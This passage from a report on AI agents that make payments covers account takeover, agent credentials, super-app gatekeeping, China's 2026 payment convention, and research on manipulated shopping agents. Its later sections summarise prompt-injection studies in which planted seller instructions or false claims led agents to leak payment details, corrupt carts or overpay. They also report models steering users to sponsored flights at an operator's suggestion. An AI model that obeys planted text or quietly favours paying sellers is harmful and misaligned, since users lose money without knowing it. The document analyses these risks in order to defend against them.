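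GMA News reports that in 2026 GCash also began replacing texted codes with codes shown in its app. This should help against a stolen phone number or an intercepted text, since the code goes only to an app where the user is already logged in. A scammer could presumably still call the user and persuade them to read the code out.

### Three ways to take over an agent

An attacker who steals the user's login can do whatever the user could do, including giving orders to the user's agent or linking a new one. Linking a new agent may be the worse problem, because that agent could keep its permission to spend even if a password change locks the attacker out. Anyone recovering an account therefore needs to check the list of linked agents as well as change the password.

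An attacker can instead steal the agent's access token, which the wallet issues when the user links the agent and which the agent presents in place of a password. The user's login details stay safe, and the user may not notice the theft because there is no strange login to trigger an alert. Changing the password may not cancel the token, depending on the wallet. The company that runs the agent may also store tokens on its servers, where one break-in could expose thousands of users.

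In the third case the attacker steals nothing, but plants text that controls the agent when the agent reads it. This is usually called prompt injection. The agent, its token and its server are all genuine, so the resulting payment is a misled-agent payment rather than an unauthorised one. Changing the password or token doesn't help, because the agent may read the same text again and do the same thing. Sellers can also use text to sway an agent's choice of product, which is a milder problem.

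An agent can also weaken the checks that protect the user's login. Many people will want an agent that reads their texts and email, for instance to find out when a parcel is due. The same agent can see one-time codes and password-reset messages, so whoever controls it may be able to use them to get past those checks. In the UPI study, the attacker's app was dangerous in large part because it had permission to read incoming texts.

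### Fraud signals that stop working

Payment providers check customers' behavior as well as their passwords and codes. *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga, 2026) describes systems that measure how a customer types, swipes and spends, and can detect something unusual in milliseconds. Much of this information loses its meaning if software makes the payment.

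| Signal | What it shows when a person pays | What it shows when an agent pays | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Whether this is the customer's usual phone | A company's server, or the usual phone whoever is instructing the agent | A secret key tied to one installation of the agent |
| Location | Whether the customer is somewhere plausible | Possibly a data centre in another country | The delivery address, or where the user last approved something |
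| Typing and swiping | Whether the movements match the customer's | Nothing about the customer | No direct equivalent, though the agent's speed and order of requests may help |
| Habits | Usual shops, times and amounts | New shops at odd hours, because the agent looks for bargains | The user's mandate and the agent's own payment history |

Older fraud software recognised bots well because bots moved through a site differently from people and didn't run on the customer's device. Faulkner points out that agents acting for customers don't behave like those bots. A bank that blocks anything unusual will therefore stop honest customers' agents, but becoming more lenient may let thieves through. In Darwinium's survey, 55 per cent of respondents had seen legitimate agent activity on customer accounts.

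Habits probably keep more of their value than the other signals. An agent that restocks a kitchen should buy roughly what the household has always bought, even if it orders at four in the morning. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), Ogunsusi, who works on fraud risk at American Express, tested this by adding simulated agents, spending limits and attacks to an artificial set of payments and training a program to find the fraud.

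Information about past behaviour raised the program's F1 score, a combined measure of how many frauds it catches and how often its alarms are right, from 52 to 67 per cent. Adding information about the agent raised it only to 69 per cent. The whole system, including fixed rules on what each agent could do, caught over 99 per cent of cases of a false agent impersonating a real one, and every payment outside an agent's permitted scope. It caught only 72 per cent of compromised agents, which are genuine agents that an attacker has manipulated or taken over.

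A computer can easily check a payment against a recorded limit, so the perfect score is not very impressive. The 72 per cent figure is more informative because it suggests that a genuine agent under someone else's control is the hardest case to recognise. But the simulation's design determined how hard the attacks were to detect, so none of these figures predicts what a real bank would catch.

### Credentials for agents

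A provider can recover some of the lost information by giving each agent its own credential, separate from the user's password, so that it knows when an agent is paying and which one. The user can also remove one agent without changing every other login. Deciding which agents should get a credential is a separate task. Visa and Mastercard are both working on ways to identify agents and record what the customer authorised, according to Electronic Payments International. The article, written by the head of a fraud-detection company, also warns that a valid credential doesn't prove a valid decision, which is already the central problem in account takeover.

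The credential should expire soon after it is issued. KT's attackers had access for 332 days with credentials that lasted ten years. If each had lasted 30 days, the attackers would have needed a new one at least 11 times, and KT could have refused each time. This works only if renewal requires something the thief doesn't have, because otherwise the thief can keep renewing the credential indefinitely.

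One solution is a form of device binding for agents. The agent signs each request with a secret key kept in protected hardware, and the provider rejects any request without the right signature. A thief who copied the agent's token from a log or a database could not use it elsewhere. This does not help if the attacker controls the machine that holds the key, or controls the agent through planted text.

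A provider can also issue a credential for a single purchase. If a credential is valid only for an 18-yuan payment to one branch of Luckin Coffee in the next ten minutes, a thief can do little with it except make that payment. Similarly, European Union rules have long required the authentication code for a person's online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee. Ant's one-time credentials for agents also limit reuse. Neither approach helps if an attacker already controls the agent when it requests the credential.

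When something goes wrong, the user needs to stop the agent immediately. GCash introduced a useful model for this in June 2026. Users can lock their account from inside the app or, if a thief has the phone, from outside it. The lock ends all sessions, blocks outgoing payments and prevents changes to account details. Mynt, which operates GCash, says that unlocking requires extra identity checks. Users can also see the merchants and apps linked to their wallet and unlink any of them in two steps.

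A wallet used by agents would need to let the user lock the whole account or block a single agent. Locking the whole account is right after a stolen login, but a user whose coffee agent is misbehaving should still be able to pay for the bus. The wallet should enforce both controls, because an agent could ignore them.

Even an excellent lock only helps if someone notices the takeover in time, and Chen's ten password-free payments took only about three minutes. The wallet could automatically suspend an agent after, say, three payments in a minute and ask the user whether to continue. This would occasionally interrupt legitimate shopping, but the user could restart the agent after checking the payments.

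### Whether agents make takeover rarer

Agents could plausibly reduce account takeover, because users would type fewer passwords and codes. The older cases partly support this. People can't reuse a random token on other websites, as they did with their 7pay passwords, and they can't easily read one out to a caller. If a payment needs no texted code, an attacker like the one in the KT case also has no code to intercept.

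However, most current designs keep the user's login and its recovery process alongside the agent's access. A fraudster who would once have asked for a code to make one payment can now ask the victim to link an agent, which gives the fraudster lasting access. People who log in less often may also become less familiar with what a genuine login looks like.

Whether agents reduce takeovers overall also depends on how many stolen tokens thieves can use before they are cancelled. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users lose control of their accounts each year through stolen passwords and codes, and that agents would prevent six of these takeovers. Suppose also that the company storing the agents' tokens has a 5 per cent chance each year of a break-in that exposes all of them, and that thieves manage to use one token in 1,000 before the company cancels the rest. The expected number of new takeovers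 per 100,000 users is then 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.001, or five a year, which almost cancels the benefit. If thieves could use one token in 100, the expected number would be 50 a year, compared with six prevented.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published takeover rates for accounts with and without agents. But if each token worked only with a key on the user's own phone, thieves who broke into the company could not use the tokens they stole, and users would keep the full benefit of typing fewer passwords. The benefit would be larger if the wallet stopped accepting passwords, but the wallet would then need a very careful way to let in customers who had lost their phones.

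## Which agents and outside services may connect

A credential identifies the paying agent to a payment provider, but someone must first decide which agents and services should get one. Super-app hosts have been making that decision about mini-programs since WeChat introduced them in 2017.

### How a host admits a mini-program

On WeChat, the process has five parts:

1. **Registration.** The developer proves its identity, usually with a business licence, and receives a public ID for the mini-program and a secret key for its server.
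2. **Review.** Tencent checks each version before publication. Some services, such as medicine and finance, also need an official licence.
3. **Access to functions.** The mini-program has to ask the user before it can read a location, and only some developers may ask for a phone number.
4. **Payment.** The developer opens a merchant account. When a customer buys something, WeChat shows its own payment screen, so the mini-program never handles the password.
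5. **Removal.** If a developer breaks the rules, Tencent can switch off individual functions or take the mini-program down.

The payment screen is probably the most valuable protection here. A fraudulent mini-program might get through review, but it can't take money until the customer has seen WeChat's screen. Password-free payment removes that protection for the sellers a user has linked.

### Flaws that review missed

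Security researchers have found weaknesses in several of these controls. Lei Zhang, Zhibo Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identity Confusion in WebView-based Mobile App-in-app Ecosystems*, studied how hosts decide who may use a sensitive function. A host might check the mini-program's ID or the address of the web page on the screen, and checking the wrong one can give access to the wrong party. For example, if a trusted mini-program opens an outside web page, a host that checks only the mini-program's ID will let that page use the same functions. In the worst cases, an attacker could manipulate a user's financial account or install malware.

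*Cross Miniapp Request Forgery* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2022) examines messages between mini-programs. For example, a shop's mini-program might send customers to a second mini-program to pay, then wait for a message confirming the payment. WeChat identifies the sender of each message, but the shop has to check that it is the right one. If it doesn't, an attacker can send a false confirmation from another mini-program and get the goods for free.

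In *Don't Leak Your Keys* (2023), the same three researchers searched for the secret keys that developers receive at registration. A key should be kept only on the developer's server, but some developers had also copied it into the code that runs on users' phones, where anyone could extract it and use it to hijack customers' accounts with that developer.

| Flaw | Sample | Affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
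| Identity confusion | 47 super-apps | All 47 | The researchers reported the flaws and helped the hosts fix them |
| Forged requests | 2,571,490 mini-programs on WeChat and 148,512 on Baidu | 50,281 on WeChat and 493 on Baidu | The researchers told both hosts, but each developer has to add the missing check |
| Leaked keys | 3,450,586 mini-programs on WeChat | 40,880 | Tencent released a new interface to block the attacks |

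Only 52,394 of the 2.6 million WeChat mini-programs exchanged messages with other mini-programs, but developers of 96 per cent of those had not written the check needed to block forged requests. These vulnerable mini-programs made up about 2 per cent of the total. The researchers estimated that 55 per cent of the vulnerable mini-programs, or about 27,700, could cause direct harm such as leaked data or free shopping. These figures count weaknesses and don't show how many people lost money.

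Wang, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Uncovering and Exploiting Hidden APIs in Mobile Super Apps*, examined five super-apps, including WeChat and TikTok, and found undocumented functions in all of them. An ordinary mini-program could exploit many of these functions because the host had left out a security check. *Understanding Miniapp Malware* (2025) describes thousands of malicious mini-programs on WeChat, even though WeChat requires review.

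Better review could have caught the missing checks and leaked keys, which researchers found with automatic scans that a host could run before publication. But no review of mini-programs would have fixed identity confusion or hidden functions, because those flaws were in the super-apps themselves.

### From mini-programs to an agent's tools

An agent uses outside services through tools, each for a specific task, such as searching for flights or placing an order. A tool is a lot like a mini-program in that an outside firm builds it, a host decides whether to admit it, and it may handle a user's data and money.

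All three flaws have close equivalents in AI agents. If an agent with permission to pay opens a web page supplied by a grocery tool, the page shouldn't gain that permission. If an agent reports to a hotel's tool that the guest has paid, the tool should confirm this with the payment provider. Putting a secret key in an agent's instructions is much the same mistake as putting it in a mini-program's code, because the agent might reveal it.

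An agent's behavior is harder to predict than a mini-program's. A mini-program's code stays the same between reviews, so a scanner can usefully search it for a missing check. An agent chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one. Abao's 10,000 services alone allow about 100 million ordered pairs, and longer sequences add more, so nobody can review them all in advance.

Each call may also look harmless by itself. In Hossain and colleagues' example of raw invoices sent to an auditor, a host that had approved both the copying tool and the sending tool would have missed the problem. So a host that admits tools for agents also has to check calls as they happen, including where the data came from. Reviewing tools beforehand is still worth doing, but hosts can't rely on it as much as they do for mini-programs.

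### Two routes to a service

All of this assumes that the service has agreed to provide a tool. Without one, an agent can still operate the app's screen as a person would. It takes frequent screenshots, interprets them with a vision model, and simulates taps, swipes and typing.

The table draws on 上观新闻's *150多款App拒绝“豆包手机”，智能体争夺超级应用，从抢流量转向谈合作* (2026), which compares the two routes.

| | Approved interface | Operating the screen |
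|---|---|---|
| Work for the service | Has to build and maintain an interface | None |
| Coverage | Only services that have agreed | Almost any app |
| What the agent sees | The data the service sends | Everything on the screen, possibly including passwords and private chats |
| Control | The service sets the limits and can trace each call | The service may not be able to tell the agent from cheating software |
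| After a redesign | Keeps working | May press the wrong button |
| Main cost | Slow negotiations with each service | Battery, computing power and delay |

WeChat is taking the first route. In *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*, Cheng (2026) reports that in June 2026 Tencent began letting mini-program developers connect their services to WeChat's own AI. The programme was still in internal testing and required each developer's authorisation. Early partners included JD, KFC and the delivery company Meituan. The phone maker Honor had also connected its own agent to WeChat's through a protocol that lets agents interact.

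An approved interface is better for payments because the service can limit what the agent does and the provider can get a proper record. But the user gets only what the service chooses to offer.

### The Doubao phone assistant

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried the second route. In December 2025 it released a preview of the Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone for enthusiasts and people in the industry. A user could ask for a milk tea, and the assistant would open a delivery app, find the drink and fill in the order. It left the payment to the user, according to 深蓝财经's column *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (2026).

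Within days, WeChat logged some users out when the assistant operated it, and in Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, others had trouble logging in or had to prove repeatedly that they were human. A WeChat representative told Yicai that the company had taken no specific action and that the assistant might have triggered existing security controls. This explanation is plausible because those controls check for software that imitates a person. On 5 December ByteDance restricted the assistant in financial apps, competitive games and apps that pay users for activity.

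The consumer version arrived on 14 September 2026, and the first phone to carry it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. The assistant uses an approved interface where one exists and otherwise operates the screen. ByteDance also published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules that lets a developer refuse the assistant completely, or only on certain pages or for certain actions. CCTV's *AI手机一句话办事 为何被各大应用说“不”？* (2026) compares this to robots.txt, the file websites use to list what search engines should not copy.

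For SAEP's first 30 days, until 14 October, ByteDance's assistant could operate only apps whose developers had agreed. Since then, ByteDance has treated silence as consent and begun gradually opening apps to the assistant, according to their risk. A large company will notice the deadline, but the developer of a small app may never have heard of SAEP. Developers can still refuse later, and ByteDance promises to respond within three working days. Like robots.txt, SAEP relies on voluntary compliance, and it doesn't bind anyone else's assistant.

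Most of the largest services refused to let the Doubao phone's AI agent use their apps. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) counts 151 refusals, while 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) gives 155, after two updates on the same day. Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and the video company Kuaishou accounted for 114 of the 155. Alipay, several banks and the three big telecom operators also refused. People can still use all these apps by hand on the phone.

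In the same week, the AI company StepFun launched a phone whose agent relies almost entirely on approved interfaces. It began with about 100 partners, including Alipay, which had refused Doubao. But WeChat and Taobao were missing again. Douyin, ByteDance's video app and its most important one, was also missing, even though ByteDance was asking other companies for access.

### Whether a host should be able to refuse

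Apps have a strong security case for refusing agents where money or private messages are involved. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) lists the main risks, including mistaken orders, exposure of account data and uncertainty over who would be responsible. An agent on the user's own phone also gets around device binding, because its taps come from the registered device. Chats also contain messages from other people, who haven't agreed to let an agent read them even if the phone's owner has.

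Hosts also have a commercial reason to refuse. Shopping apps earn money from the adverts and recommendations people see while browsing. If an agent does the browsing, the app may be reduced to delivering orders for a commission, as 定焦One's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) explains. An engineer quoted there thinks the companies could agree on commissions fairly easily, but not on who owns the customer relationship or decides what to recommend.

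A host can reasonably argue that it built the service and shouldn't have to let a competitor use it for free. But a host that can refuse competitors can also keep out an agent that would find users a better price elsewhere. Tencent and Alibaba both have their own agents, so they gain if people can't use Doubao's.

The refusal list doesn't include the companies' reasons, but their other choices offer some clues. Alipay refused an agent that operates the screen and accepted one that uses an interface, which fits the security explanation well. Meituan's choices fit it less well, because it opened its errand service to StepFun but not its food delivery, although both involve addresses and payments. Meituan was also preparing to offer food delivery through WeChat's AI. It may trust WeChat more after years of working with it, but it seems more likely that food delivery is too valuable to share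 with a newcomer.

The refusals by AI chatbots such as DeepSeek and Kimi also look mainly commercial. Chatbots hold private conversations, so there is some security risk, but far less than with bank accounts.

It would therefore be reasonable to let a host block agents from making payments or sending messages by operating its screens, and to expect more justification if it also refuses an agent that meets the security conditions of its approved interface. The host could publish those conditions and apply them to its own agent too. This would not settle the argument about advertising income, but the host would find it harder to present a refusal made for commercial reasons as a security measure.

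### The Chinese convention of August 2026

China's Payment & Clearing Association has begun to set such conditions for payments. Its convention on agent payments took effect on its release on 24 August 2026. It applies to members that manage accounts, process or clear agent payments, or handle them for merchants. The association includes banks and all the major licensed payment firms, so most agent payments in China should pass through at least one member.

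The convention's best-known idea is "know your agent". Under "know your customer" rules, banks already have to check who people are before opening accounts for them. Know-your-agent checks would identify a paying agent and tie it to a responsible user and developer.

Members don't yet have to carry out these checks. Both Du and Xinhua's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026) report that members should "further explore" building a know-your-agent mechanism, which a member could probably satisfy with a pilot project. Yicai Global's English report says members must build one, which is stronger than the Chinese wording.

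Other parts are firmer:

| Subject | What members are to do | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Core functions | Leave account management, processing and settlement to licensed firms | Firm, and payment firms in China need a licence anyway |
| Autonomous payments | Notify the association, assess the service and test its security before launch | A clear duty, but the association doesn't have to approve the launch |
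| Authorisation | Define what the agent may do, sign an agreement with the user, and verify the user's identity and intent | A duty, with the details left to members |
| Tiered management | Sort services by risk and use measures such as transaction limits | A duty, apparently without a common limit |
| Outside developers | Control the risks of working with them | A general duty |
| Know your agent | Explore a system of checks | An aim |

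Tests before an autonomous launch must check that the service works, is technically secure and meets ethical standards. Members also need human support, risk monitoring, an emergency plan and a way to roll the service back. These rules apply only to the two autonomous stages, so they don't yet cover most agent payments in China.

Even the convention's firm provisions are self-regulation. The association wrote them under the central bank's guidance, and Xinhua calls the convention a "soft" method of governance. A member that ignored it would risk its standing with the association and might draw the central bank's attention. That could matter a lot to a licensed company, but it is not a fine set by law. The principle that payment providers are responsible for their services is also self-regulation.

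The convention applies to agent developers only indirectly, through their contracts with members. A bank, for example, could refuse to work with a developer who won't say who operates an agent. But the convention would have done little about the Doubao dispute. Doubao's assistant left payment to the user, and Tencent and Alibaba refused it even though they knew which company had built it.

The convention bars its members from using exclusive deals, forced bundling or cheap subsidies to limit users' choice. It is debatable whether Alibaba's 3 billion yuan giveaway in February would have broken this rule, since people who took a free drink could still use other apps. The ban on exclusive deals also doesn't clearly require a host to admit a rival's agent.

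### How card networks identify agents

Card networks can't rely on a single host, because the agent, the shop and the bank may all belong to different companies. Visa and UnionPay both give each agent an identity that others can check, but they put the check in different places.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which the company announced in October 2025, lets a shop recognise an agent when it visits the shop's website:

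1. Visa vets the agent and lists its public key, which anyone can use to check the agent's signature.
2. The agent signs each request with a private key that only it holds. The signature covers the shop's web address and the time, so a thief can't copy it and use it at another shop or much later.
3. The shop, or a security company working for it, checks the signature against the public key.
4. A label in the request shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay.

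A shop can therefore let a recognised agent in and keep refusing unknown software.

UnionPay's approach puts more weight on a central register. Its Agentic Payment Open Protocol, released in April 2026, covers an agent's identity from registration to deregistration, including updates (UnionPay, 2026). It also registers what the user wants and checks that the payment matches. In the first test, an AI assistant found a taxi in Hong Kong and completed the booking. Caixin reports that UnionPay has also proposed a registration platform for know-your-agent checks, modelled on the certification of cash machines. UnionPay would combine this with checks on merchants, the agent's operator and the user's real name.

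| | Visa | UnionPay |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this visitor to the shop a recognised agent? | Is this a registered agent, and does the payment match what the user wanted? |
| Who checks | The shop or its security company | The network, together with the firms that connect to it |
| Evidence | A fresh signature on each request | Entries for the agent and the user's intent |
| Most useful for | Telling agents from hostile bots | Tracing a disputed payment |

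The two approaches overlap, since Visa's agents can also pass on details about the customer and payment, and a shop could check UnionPay's register. UnionPay's looks better suited to catching a payment outside the agent's mandate, because an order for the wrong drink can still carry a valid signature. But it also requires more from everyone involved, and a vague request will still produce a vague entry. UnionPay's plan for deregistration is sensible, given that KT's lost equipment kept its access to the phone network.

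An agent is harder to certify than a cash machine, which a bank can test and expect to behave the same way next year. A developer might change an agent's model or instructions overnight. Registration would have to record such changes and sometimes require a new test. Otherwise, the network could have the correct name and developer on record for an agent that is quite different from the one it tested.

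Developers may also have to register several times. Payment and technology companies released more than ten protocols for agent payments in a year, and many work poorly together, according to Wu's article for Xinhua. In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a shared know-your-agent framework (Ant International, 2026). They plan to agree on principles for identifying agents, while each network continues to verify agents and make decisions itself. This could spare developers some paperwork, but one network may still refuse an agent that another accepts.

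## Agents that are misled or serve someone else

A genuine agent with a secure account and a valid mandate can still buy the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks for a hot latte for under 20 yuan. One nearby café sells it for 14 yuan and another sells the same drink for 19, and the agent orders the 19-yuan one. The payment provider has no reason to stop the payment, because it has verified the agent, and the price is within the limit.

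The more expensive café may have misled the agent, for example by claiming on its menu page that the other café had closed. Or the operator (the company that runs the agent) may earn a commission from the more expensive café. A misled agent is trying to serve the user but has bad information, whereas an agent whose operator has a conflict of interest may use good information for someone else's benefit. The user loses five yuan either way and will probably never know. Even a user who later noticed the cheaper latte might simply think the agent had chosen badly, so an operator's favouritism could easily be mistaken for a regretted payment.

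### Overcharging by mobile-money vendors in Ghana

People handled payments for others long before AI agents did, and some of them cheated. In rural Ghana, customers deposit and withdraw mobile money through local vendors, mostly small shops that also sell other things. The mobile-money companies set the fees and forbid vendors to change them but don't monitor what vendors charge, and customers learn little about the official fees when they sign up.

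For *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, Annan (2023) sent trained auditors to make real transactions with mobile money vendors in Ghana and compared the fees with the official ones. Vendors overcharged on 22 per cent of 663 transactions, according to J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*. Customers were right to be suspicious, but they believed the figure was 59 per cent, so honest vendors got little credit.

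Annan then randomly divided 130 local markets into four groups. Customers in 31 markets learned the official fees for common transactions. Customers in another 32 received a toll-free number for reporting overcharging, those in 35 received both, and those in the remaining 32 received neither. Vendors knew what their customers had learned.

In the markets that received no information, vendors overcharged on 29 per cent of transactions. The information reduced this by 21 percentage points, or 72 per cent, and Annan (2025), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, reports the same result. The information worked best when it included both fees and a reporting number. Other vendors in the same markets also overcharged less, by 15 points according to J-PAL and 21 according to the 2023 draft. Treated vendors' mobile-money sales rose by more than half, so overcharging had probably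 hurt vendors as a group, even though each one gained from it.

Competition also helped. In a later trial, the arrival of new vendors cut misconduct by half, according to IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition to Improve Services*. *Randomized Entry* (Annan, 2025) also reports better service and lower markups.

These remedies only partly apply to AI agents. A customer in Ghana who knew the official fee could recognise an overcharge immediately. But there is no official answer to which latte an agent should buy, and a user can't report a better offer they never saw. Competition between agents could still discipline operators, but less so where a host can keep rival agents out.

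### What sways an agent's choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out why an agent picks one product over another. The agent saw eight products on a page, such as staplers or toothpaste, and put one in the cart. The researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels across 500 versions of each of eight product categories to measure each feature's effect separately.

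In their statistical model, every product has a score U, which adds up the effects of those features. The chance that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

The same model can be used to estimate a label's value in money. If b is the label's effect on the score and c is the size of log price's effect, a seller with the label can raise its price by a fraction exp(b/c) − 1 without making the agent less likely to buy from it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and a shop's "Overall Pick" label, b is 1.897 and c is 2.190, which gives a price rise of 138 per cent.

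| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a product that starts at 10%, with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The same product with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that "Overall Pick" would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Price rise that twice as many reviews would offset | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Advertising made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product, while the shop's own recommendation made them much more likely to choose it. A marketplace could therefore favour its own products, or those of its best-paying sellers, far more effectively with a recommendation than with an advert. The last row suggests why fake reviews would be worth buying. Allouah and colleagues didn't test fake reviews, but an agent that sees only the number of reviews can't tell which are real.

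Honest marketing also influenced purchases. The researchers had another AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one added 23.6 points.

These models are now old, and the agents had no instructions about what the user wanted. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's recommendation. The models also favoured products at the top of the page, and telling them to ignore position hardly helped. More recently, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affects the final choice mainly when a model is set to reason less. That bias therefore depends partly on how much computing the operator pays for.

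*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal or a contractor among agents for 300 businesses. If a purchase met all of a customer's requirements, the customer gained the value of getting what they wanted, set at twice the average price, minus the price they paid. If it didn't, they lost the price they paid. A customer who wanted a $10 meal with outdoor seating would gain about $10 from the right restaurant and lose $10 at one with no seats outside.

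Some businesses then put invented awards, fake reviews, health scares about competitors or planted instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often got them to send every payment to the dishonest business. The fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

Every model also tended to accept the first reasonable offer. First offers won 60 to 100 per cent of the time, while in most cases third offers almost never won. A filter for false claims wouldn't help, because a business that replies quickly hasn't deceived anyone, so the agent has to wait and compare offers. Showing agents more businesses made results worse, and reduced customers' total gain by 44 per cent for GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting.

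### Valid signatures on a steered choice

The signed mandates in Google's AP2 protocol prove what a user authorised, but not whether someone manipulated the agent's choice. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) described the first published attacks on the protocol. Louck, Dvir and Stulman have since measured the problem on a larger scale in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026).

Louck and colleagues assumed an honest user and a dishonest seller. The seller controls the text of its listings, the order in which its products appear and the contents of the carts it signs, but not the user's request or the model itself. On the inexpensive Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use or are moving to, planted instructions made the agent look up another user's payment details in 90 per cent of trials and corrupted the cart in 56 per cent. The researchers had improved the wording of these instructions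 over several rounds, so the rates reflect the success of a persistent attacker.

The third attack used a false factual claim instead of an instruction. For instance, the seller said that the cheaper of two suitable products was no longer available, and the agent switched to the more expensive one.

| Model | Trials in which the false claim worked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
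| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Each cart that came from a false claim contained a real product at its advertised price, so it matched the listing. Checks that compared the cart with the listing therefore accepted all 68 of these carts, though they stopped altered carts.

The researchers also tried such claims on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted one into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant found the same text on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials, but it did so in none of the 12 trials using a page without the claim. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Google's filter apparently covered what users type but not what sellers write, which is a serious gap in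 a shopping assistant.

As a defence, Louck and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user whenever it picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 steered carts. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, and in all 16 the user hadn't stated a budget. The agent doesn't ask if the user has stated a budget. That is convenient, but in the latte example the user has already allowed up to 20 yuan, so the rule would let the 19-yuan latte through.

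### When the operator favours a seller

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight advisers for a travel company. The company's instructions suggested, but didn't require, that the model favour airlines that paid a commission. The options were a cheap, unsponsored flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward particular airlines couldn't explain the results.

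Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64 per cent of the time to users who seemed well off and 49 per cent to users who seemed poor. A rich traveller can better afford the more expensive flight but still wastes money on it.

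These models favoured sponsors much more than the models in Allouah and colleagues' shop, which penalised sponsored products. This is probably because the shop's "Sponsored" label was part of a web page, while the travel company's request was in the operator's instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) points out that current chat models give priority to the operator's instructions. An agent can therefore resist sellers' influence and still promote whichever seller its operator prefers.

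People also follow such recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular readers to choose a book from it.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what the system had promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
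| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average accuracy score, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. Sponsored placement alone had little effect, so most of the influence came from what the chatbot said.

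It is less clear that the participants were worse off. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the promotion, a net total of about 5 per cent of all participants in those groups switched to taking the money. Choosing a book is also a matter of taste, unlike paying double for an equivalent flight, which is a plain loss. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) rightly warns against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of what a user gains.

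Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that compare prices with what they have learned about the user's preferences and willingness to pay. An agent could use this knowledge to rule out things the user can't afford, but an operator with access to the user's spending could also use it to work out how much extra the user would pay.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

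There is decent evidence that better models are harder to fool. Stronger models resisted most of the manipulation in Microsoft's market, and more reasoning reduces position bias. Claude Opus 5 almost never fell for the false claims about products. Instead, it checked them with the seller, suggested something else or declined to recommend the more expensive brand. This suggests that developers can train a model to verify what sellers tell it.

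More capable models aren't necessarily harder to mislead. Google's larger Pro models were about as easy to mislead as its cheapest ones, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older 2.5 version. The premium version of Google's assistant correctly identified the planted text as a test of its defences in one trial, but followed the same text in 11 of the other 12. Newer models may well do better, but a wallet provider would need to test each one for this weakness.

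Greater competence does even less about an operator's conflict of interest, since a more capable agent can also serve the operator better. It can understand what the user needs and still choose a seller that pays the operator. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) argues that better assistance can make advertising more valuable, because a model that understands a request well can match adverts to it better. Better assistance also gives users more to lose when adverts interfere, so a company might keep its assistant honest to avoid driving them away. That incentive is weak if users can't tell when the agent has favoured someone else.

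### Disclosing payments and rejected options

Requiring operators to disclose payments from sellers may not help much. In the e-book experiment, a warning and clear labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure would probably help even less when an agent makes the payment, because the user may not be there to read it.

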